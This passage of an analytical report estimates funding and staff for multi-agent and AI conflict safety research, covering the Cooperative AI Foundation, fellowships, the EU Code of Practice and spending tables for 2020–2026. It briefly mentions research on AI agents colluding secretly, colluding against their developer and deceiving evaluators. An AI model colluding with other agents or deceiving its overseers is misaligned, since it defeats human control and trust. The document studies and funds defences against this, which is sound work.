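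Attendance at the Cooperative AI Summer School rose to over 65 in July 2025 (Cooperative AI Foundation, *Cooperative AI Summer School 2025*, 2025) and fell to 45 in August 2026 (Cooperative AI Foundation, *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap*, 2026). These numbers may reflect venue size or the selection of applicants more than interest in the school.

Applications for the PhD fellowship are a better measure of interest. The second round attracted 240 applications for 14 places, compared with 150 for 16 places in the first. That is an increase of 60%, but *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2026) reports 35%, which would imply about 178 applications in the first round. As with the $10 million call, collusion gets more attention than threats. One new fellow will study how agents coordinate secretly, another will build decoy agents to detect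 collusion, and a third will look for ways to build consensus when people delegate decisions to AI.

Careers are better evidence than surveys because they show what people chose to do, but nobody seems to have published a full list of where former fellows and attendees work. The six people in the table are the ones whose careers are easiest to trace, so they are not a representative sample.

| Person | Support or programme | What followed |
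|---|---|---|
| Christian Schroeder de Witt | Foundation grant to Oxford, 2021 | Leads a laboratory for multi-agent security |
| Caspar Oesterheld | Assistant director of FOCAL | Works on models' reasoning at Redwood Research |
| Emanuel Tewolde | Foundation's first PhD fellowship | Studies at FOCAL |
| Daniel Tan | Center's summer fellowship, 2025 | Joined the center's experimental team |
| Mia Taylor | Foundation grant on spite, 2025 | Left the center in August 2025 |
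| Akash Kundu | Concordia contest, 2024 | Fellow in a Cape Town programme, 2026 |

Schroeder de Witt is the clearest success, although he might have had a similar career without the grant. MATS describes Oesterheld's work as research on models' conceptual reasoning, much of it in collaboration with Anthropic, but he was still publishing on safe Pareto improvements in November 2026, so his job title doesn't reflect everything he works on. Tan stayed at the center but joined the team that mostly studies single models.

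The fellowships also support people already in the field. Tewolde was a doctoral student of Conitzer's when he became a fellow, as the Cooperative AI Foundation noted at the time. Another of the first fellows, Daphne Cornelisse, was in the second year of a PhD at New York University with Eugene Vinitsky, who has a grant from the foundation. The fellowships did not persuade either of them to start a PhD, but the money may help such students do better research or keep them from changing subject.

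The Cape Town fellowship may have done more to bring in new people, because it was the first of its kind in Africa. But the foundation was only partly responsible for it. AI Safety South Africa led the project, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund also funded it, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* (2026). If each of the three funders counted every fellow as its own result, a programme with ten fellows would appear to have trained 30.

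The foundation's retreat for senior researchers has the same weakness as the summer school. A majority of respondents to its 2024 survey said it had led to new projects or collaborations. The foundation could check this fairly easily by asking them a year or two later which projects had gone ahead.

### The risk report and the European Code of Practice

The foundation's main contribution to policy is *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and others, 2025), published on 19 February 2025. Lewis Hammond is the foundation's research director, so its staff budget paid for part of the work. The foundation wanted to give researchers and policymakers a common reference, and to explain why these risks differ from those of a single system. The report distinguishes between miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Two agents that both want a firm's order to arrive miscoordinate if each leaves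 the other to place it. Agents with different aims may come into conflict and carry out threats against each other, and suppliers' agents that ought to compete may collude to fix prices.

The report is broader than Clifton's agenda, which focuses mainly on conflict, and it gives funders and regulators a way to discuss the whole area. The $10 million call in 2026 covers many of the same topics, but the foundation helped write both, so the similarity doesn't show that the report persuaded the other funders.

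In 2024 the foundation also presented a shortened draft of its report to the consultation on the EU's Code of Practice and joined the working groups on types of risk and how to reduce them. Developers of general-purpose AI models can use the Code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The foundation says in its accounts that later versions of the Code included most of its additions on multi-agent risk.

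If that is right, it may be the foundation's most important result, because a sentence in the Code could affect every developer that signs it. But the claim comes from the foundation itself, which counts the additions without saying how long or important they were. The claim also refers to successive versions of the Code, so it is unclear how much of the wording survived in the final one. Inclusion in a list of risks would be a smaller achievement than a requirement to test for them, because a company could mention collusion in a risk assessment and still test each of its models alone.

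Without the foundation, the drafters might have heard about these risks from academics or other charities, several of which were concerned about AI agents. Developers had little reason to raise the risks, since doing so would mean more work and might make them responsible for harm that another company's system had helped cause. A small specialist charity can make a difference here because drafting committees need specific wording and few others have a reason to write it. The time the foundation's staff spent on this probably cost less than a single university grant.

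The foundation has continued to work on policy. In 2025 it paid the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute to study how interacting AI agents could threaten international security, partly to make diplomats aware of the risks. In late August and early September 2026 it published lessons from recent multi-agent incidents and a memo on principles and thresholds for governing multi-agent AI. It is too soon to say whether governments will use them.

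### How long to wait for results

When asked about its impact, the foundation says that the effects of its work usually take years to appear. Tilli (2025) explained in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* that many of the foundation's grants were for unfinished projects, so the first impact report had to focus on activities and the reasons to expect them to be useful. The trustees make the same argument in the 2024 accounts.

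It is too early to judge most of the funding by its results. The Michigan and Washington grants were due to run until 2026, and a student who began a PhD in 2025 might finish in 2029. Work on safe Pareto improvements has taken even longer. Oesterheld gave his talk in 2017 and the first paper followed in 2021, so a funder judging the idea after three years would have found almost no results. In 2026 the center was still working out what to ask of AI companies.

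But the same history is also worrying, because companies already deploy agents that interact, and a theory that takes another nine years to reach these companies may come too late to influence how they build them. There is less reason for patience with the contests and summer schools, since the foundation could already check what participants did next.

The Cooperative AI Foundation can also make its reply easier to test by publishing a second impact report. It said that its first would begin a yearly comparison of results with expectations, but its list of posts up to September 2026 includes no second report.

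## The area's share of AI safety money and staff

Multi-agent safety received a few percent of the money spent on AI safety between 2020 and 2024, and probably little more than 1% in 2026. Spending rose from perhaps $1–2 million in 2020 to about $6 million in 2024. It seems to have grown little since then, while funding for the rest of the field has multiplied. AI conflict research now gets well under 1% of AI safety money. These shares depend on several guesses, so the ranges below are more reliable than any single figure.

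### Building the figure for 2024

We start with 2024 because both specialist charities have audited accounts for that year. The Cooperative AI Foundation spent £1.73 million, according to OpenCharities, and the Center on Long-Term Risk spent £2.36 million, according to the Charity Commission. Together they spent $5.2 million and employed an average of 23 people, including support staff. Dollar figures converted from pounds use a rate of $1.28 for years up to 2024 and $1.33 for later years.

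| Step, 2024 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Recorded spending of the two charities | 5.2 |
| Remove the grants the foundation awarded that year | −1.3 |
| Add one year's share of its 2023 and 2024 awards | +1.2 to +1.8 |
| Add one year of Macroscopic's $3 million gift to FOCAL | +0.6 |
| Add Foresight Institute grants for multi-agent security | 0 to +0.5 |
| Total | 5.7 to 6.8 |

The Cooperative AI Foundation records a grant when it offers the money, but a university spends it over several years. For example, the foundation gave Harvard $233,264 for a project in 2024 and 2025 on aligning AI with groups of people. About $117,000 of that counts toward 2024, although the foundation seems to have recorded the whole sum in 2023. The lower figure in the third row is based on spreading every award over three calendar years, and the higher figure on spreading it over two.

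The foundation's awards already include the $500,000 it gave FOCAL, the Carnegie Mellon laboratory, so only Macroscopic's $3 million is additional. Spreading that $3 million over five years is a guess. Macroscopic's payments to the foundation don't appear, because the foundation's spending already includes them.

This broad count includes the center's rent, its work on other s-risks, and the foundation's grant for AI that helps human negotiators. A narrow count would cover only AI conflict research. Conflict took up most of the center's research effort in 2024, so half to three-quarters of its spending seems a fair range, or $1.5 million to $2.3 million. Adding between half and all of FOCAL's $700,000 a year brings the total to between $1.9 million and $3 million. Without the center's unusually high office costs that year, the total would be $1.2 million to $2 million.

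### The other three years

The center, then still part of a Swiss charity, is the only specialist organisation to count for 2020. It spent $1 million to $2 million that year if its spending was between half and all of what it spent in its first period as a British charity. Perhaps $0.5 million to $1.5 million of this went to conflict research. This estimate is probably too low because it leaves out academics who worked on the subject without a grant for it.

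By 2022 the center was spending about $2.2 million a year, and its Swiss affiliate funded another $300,000 in grants. The foundation's running costs, its Oxford grant and the new laboratory at Carnegie Mellon add $0.6 million to $1 million, depending on how quickly the laboratory started work. The total is $3 million to $3.5 million, including $1.3 million to $2.3 million for conflict research.

The 2026 figure is the least certain because neither charity has published accounts for 2025 or 2026. The center's 2025 budget was about $2 million. The foundation's staff has nearly doubled since 2024, so its running costs are probably $0.9 million to $1.6 million, and it has another $0.3 million to $0.8 million of grants in use. The Oxford group's new awards average about $1 million a year, and FOCAL's gift provides $0.6 million if it lasts until then. The AI Safety Fund and Foresight might add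 $0.5 million to $1.4 million.

ARIA's Scaling Trust programme could add as much as $1.5 million. This assumes that its first nine awards total £20 million and that 22% of the work is safety research. It also assumes that the awards run for two years from mid-2026, so that a quarter of the money pays for work that year. The $10 million call adds nothing to spending in 2026, because the partners had not announced any awards by early December. The broad total is therefore between $5 million and $9 million, which may be no higher than in 2024.

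Conflict research probably received $1 million to $1.6 million in 2026, mostly at the center and FOCAL. Funding has fallen since 2024, mostly because the center's office is cheaper and partly because of the move towards model personas.

### What the whole field spends

Nobody collects financial accounts for all of AI safety. Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* adds up grants from the main funders' databases. It counts only work on risks from advanced AI, excluding subjects such as privacy and fairness, and subtracts Open Philanthropy's gifts to the Long-Term Future Fund to avoid counting the same money twice.

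McAleese also cites earlier estimates. The careers charity 80,000 Hours put spending by effective altruism donors at about $40 million in 2019, and the philosopher Toby Ord put total spending on AI risk at $10 million to $50 million in 2020. For 2023, McAleese's figures for the three main funds add up to about $80 million. He found that giving had risen by an average of $13 million a year, which would imply about $67 million for 2022. The short-lived FTX Future Fund may have given another $32 million that year, which would bring the total to $99 million.

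*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts 2024 funding at $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy, $13.2 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $4 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, or about $81 million in total. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, reports a much higher figure for itself in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It says it committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and supporting people who enter the field). This figure uses a wider definition and may include grants that were not in the public database. With this figure in place of the $63.6 million, and up to $30 million more from Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, the total is up to $215 million.

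The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) is the best guide to the last two years. It lists 11 funders that gave about $550 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. Some of these numbers are rough. For example, the $350 million estimate for Longview is simply double what it gave in the first half of the year. The list also counts some money twice when one funder gives to another, although its compilers don't think this changes the overall picture.

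These totals leave out most spending by AI companies. McAleese estimated that spending from the size of each company's safety team and a typical salary, then doubled the result to cover offices, computing power and other costs. This gave about $32 million a year for four companies, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. His estimates for academic research ranged from $220,000 to $64 million a year, mainly because it is unclear how much ordinary computer science counts as safety research.

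### The resulting shares

The table compares multi-agent spending with grants to AI safety as a whole. For 2026 it uses grants made in 2025, because organisations usually need months to hire people and spend new money.

| Year | Whole field ($ million) | Multi-agent safety ($ million) | Share | AI conflict research ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 40 | 1–2 | 2.5–5% | 0.5–1.5 | 1–4% |
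| 2022 | 67–99 | 3–3.5 | 3–5% | 1.3–2.3 | 1–3% |
| 2024 | 81–215 | 5.7–6.8 | 3–8% | 1.9–3 | 1–4% |
| 2026 | 550 | 5–9 | 1–1.6% | 1–1.6 | 0.2–0.3% |

The ranges for the first three years overlap too much to show whether the share rose or fell. The evidence for a drop by 2026 is stronger. Part of the drop comes from the change of source, since the 2025 total includes policy work that McAleese mostly left out. But Coefficient Giving's figures for its technical portfolio don't have this problem, and they grew from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. The funder expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, about six times as much as in 2024.

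Comparing new commitments to the area with funders' expected giving produces a similar share. New commitments to multi-agent safety in 2026 include the $10 million call, perhaps $6 million for the charities and universities, and up to $15 million from Scaling Trust. These total $16 million to $31 million, or 0.9% to 1.7% of the $1.8 billion that funders expect to give. The estimate may be slightly too high, because ARIA and the foundation could be paying for their parts of the call out of money already counted in the total.

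Counting company spending would lower the share further unless a good part of it went to multi-agent work. If 500 people at AI companies worked on safety at McAleese's upper cost of $600,000 each, that would add $300 million a year to the field's spending.

### People

Staff numbers should depend less than funding on the price of computing power. Organisations known for AI safety had the equivalent of about 300 full-time staff in technical research in 2022 and 620 in 2025, according to estimates based mostly on their websites. These totals leave out many academics, and probably most of the company employees who work on making existing models follow instructions.

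Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates staff by research agenda instead of by employer. It lists six agendas under "Multi-agent first".

| Agenda | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|
| Theory for aligning multiple AIs | 10 |
| Tools for aligning multiple AIs | 10–15 |
| Fitting AI into human practices and institutions | 5 |
| Deriving an AI's values from a social contract | 5–10 |
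| Aligning AI with people who hold different values | 5–15 |
| Aligning markets, cultures and other systems | 5–10 |
| Total | 40–65 |

Only the theory and tools agendas are clearly about interactions between AI systems. They have 20 to 25 full-time-equivalent staff, or 3% to 4% of the 620. But Arb Research also estimates that more than 500 people work "in some sense" on adjusting models' outputs during and after training, mostly at companies. Including them in the total would cut the share to about 2%.

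Arb Research made these estimates quickly, spending about two hours on each entry and relying on public information, though it asked 50 safety researchers to check parts of the draft. According to the review's *Methodology* page, the same person can appear under several agendas. Seven of the nine people named under tools also appear under theory, so the true total may be below 20 if the reviewers counted any of them in full both times. The figures for large groups are even rougher. The entry for tests of model capabilities lists "100+" people in 2025, the same as in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), although the field grows by about 20% a year.

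AI conflict research probably has six to 11 full-time equivalents, or 1% to 2% of the 620 in AI safety, so one resignation can remove a tenth of its workforce. About two or three are at the center, where somewhat under half the research now concerns conflict, and the other four to eight are at FOCAL.

It is hard to tell whether the staff share has fallen. In 2022 the two charities had the equivalent of 12 full-time employees and the university groups had a few more, which would be about 5% of the field. But that count includes people who ran offices and events, while Arb Research counted only people working on research.

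The $10 million call is less than 1% of what funders expect to give in 2026, but if it pays for 22 to 33 researchers, it could double the number working on theory and tools for two years. That number could double only if the researchers are new to the subject, and both charities have struggled to find such people.

### Larger grants elsewhere

The largest grant in the field went to Resolution, a nonprofit that began in June 2026 under the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving. It announced $160 million from Coefficient Giving in the week of 10 July, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Of that, $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The other $108 million is almost 11 times the maximum value of the multi-agent call.

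| Recipient | Amount | Period | Multiple of the $10 million call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million, including $52 million with conditions | – | 16 |
| Redwood Research | More than $70 million | Two years | 7 |
| Epoch AI | $68 million | Three years | 6.8 |
| The Alignment Project's first 60 grantees | £27 million (about $36 million) | First round | 3.6 |
| FAR.AI | More than $30 million | Committed in 2025 | 3 |
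| Jacob Tsimerman's institute for mathematicians | $10 million | Initial grant | 1 |

Coefficient Giving approved the last of these grants 12 days after its first conversation with Tsimerman, a mathematician who wants leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. It committed as much to this one new institute as four organisations together offered for all of multi-agent safety. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI raised its money from several donors, including Schmidt Sciences, which runs the multi-agent call.

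Little of this money is for research on interactions between AI systems with different owners. Resolution wants stronger theoretical evidence that an AI system is aligned, and plans to use AI to speed up the research. Its small budget for outside grants is for alignment research and services that the field shares. Redwood is best known for work on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned, which can include stopping them from colluding against their developer. It also employs Oesterheld, so a little of its grant may support work on safe Pareto improvements.

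The Alignment Project is harder to classify because it funds economists and mathematicians as well as computer scientists. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans, and funded 60, at an average of £450,000 each. About 7% of applications succeeded, compared with under 1% in the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2024 call. The project's wider scope must explain some of the difference, but its help for applicants may also have contributed.

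The institute describes three of the 60 projects, one of which uses game theory. In that project, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris will study how to design rules and incentives for AI systems, and when it helps to make a system forget what it has learned. This could be useful in a market of many agents, but much of the work concerns how one system adapts to its users. Three examples are too few to estimate how many of the 60 projects are about several AI systems. If one in ten were, those six projects would receive £2.7 million (about $3.6 million) at the average grant size. That would noticeably increase total multi-agent funding but not its share of AI safety funding.

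An earlier round of grants from UK AISI included research on whether AI agents in games learn to compete or collude without anyone designing them to. When the institute announced the 60 awards, it promised another round that summer, but a similar programme in 2026 is now unlikely, according to its page *The Alignment Project*.

### What experts would fund

The most relevant survey is *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), which asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. Importance meant whether solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of harm that kills more than 100 people or costs more than $10 billion. Tractability meant whether another $10 million over two years, almost exactly the kind of fund that now exists, would bring significant progress. Multiplying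 the two average scores gave each area a "promise" score of up to 25.

In the survey, every multi-agent area ranked in the top 30, and two ranked seventh and eighth. O'Brien and colleagues recommended funding multi-agent testbeds within two years, and these testbeds became the first priority of the $10 million call. The survey ended in March 2025, more than a year before the call opened, so the money can't have influenced the answers.

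The ranking is imprecise, and a gap of several places between two areas could easily be due to chance. Of the 515 people invited, 53 took part, and they rated only areas they knew. They made 546 assessments, or about five for each area. The third-ranked area, tests for deception and similar behavior, scored 4.75 for importance and 4.25 for tractability, with four ratings of each. If one person had given it 3 for importance instead of 5, its promise score would have fallen from 20.2 to 18.1, and it would have dropped out of the top five.

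The survey team also found many of its experts by looking for people who had written important papers in each area. People who choose to study a problem tend to think it matters, though this should raise other subjects' scores too. It is more impressive that all the multi-agent areas scored well, because one enthusiastic researcher is less likely to have caused that.

But the result supports multi-agent safety in general much more than conflict research. The survey's threshold for severe harm would include a market crash caused by trading agents, while Clifton's agenda is about far larger losses from conflict between far more powerful systems. The respondents also tended to prefer practical tests and monitoring to theory, and a two-year limit counts against ideas that take as long to develop as safe Pareto improvements have.

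Governments have also begun to include the subject in their lists. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) has a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents, and "Multi-Agent Stability" is one of its ten principles. This is a sign of wider acceptance, but being listed is weak evidence of priority and doesn't fund any staff.

### Is the area still neglected?

In 2020 a single small charity specialised in these problems. Now several university groups and leading AI companies also research them, and there have been two large public funding calls. Experts rank the area highly, and both specialist charities ended 2024 with more money than they could readily spend, which is hard to reconcile with a shortage of funding. The area is arguably no longer neglected, but it could still be short of staff. Much of the companies' work also deals with their own teams of agents, and their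 customers would probably have demanded that work anyway.

A more modest claim is that only conflict research remains neglected. This is consistent with its staff of fewer than a dozen full-time equivalents and its funding of less than $2 million a year. The largest new fund excludes purely conceptual work and hardly mentions threats. One objection is that the center, which knows the case for conflict research as well as anyone, has itself moved towards model personas. Its staff may have decided that another theorist would add less than another experimenter, which would be a good reason not to expand the theory much. But losing several senior people in two years may also have influenced the choice. The disagreement then depends on how likely powerful AI systems are to threaten each other, which can't be determined from the size of the budget.

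Multi-agent safety's share of AI safety funding appears to have fallen since 2024. To grow as fast as Coefficient Giving's technical portfolio over that period, the area would have needed $34 million to $41 million in 2026. Its new commitments were $16 million to $31 million, and the upper figure already includes a generous part of ARIA's Scaling Trust programme. Counting the entire programme would raise the total to more than $80 million and reverse the conclusion, but the lower range is much easier to defend because ARIA says the programme isn't AI safety.

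A falling share isn't necessarily a problem. The 2024 share was not a carefully chosen target, and some of the new money in other areas pays for expensive things that theorists don't need. Resolution, for example, plans to pay well above the usual nonprofit salaries and buy a lot of computing power. Its research could also help with multi-agent problems, since an agent that reliably follows its owner's instructions is easier to bind to an agreement. But the purchasing agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma follow their instructions perfectly and still leave both firms worse off.

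The share could change quickly in either direction. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecasts that Macroscopic, which lists cooperation between advanced AI systems among its main interests, will give $100 million in 2026, up from $30 million. A tenth of that $100 million would match the whole multi-agent call. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports a projection by Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, that new AI fortunes could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The projection depends on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public, and it covers giving to all causes.

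Such growth would not automatically reach multi-agent safety. Coefficient Giving says its main limit is staff time, so one or two more specialists at a large funder might raise the area's share more than another $10 million funding call would.
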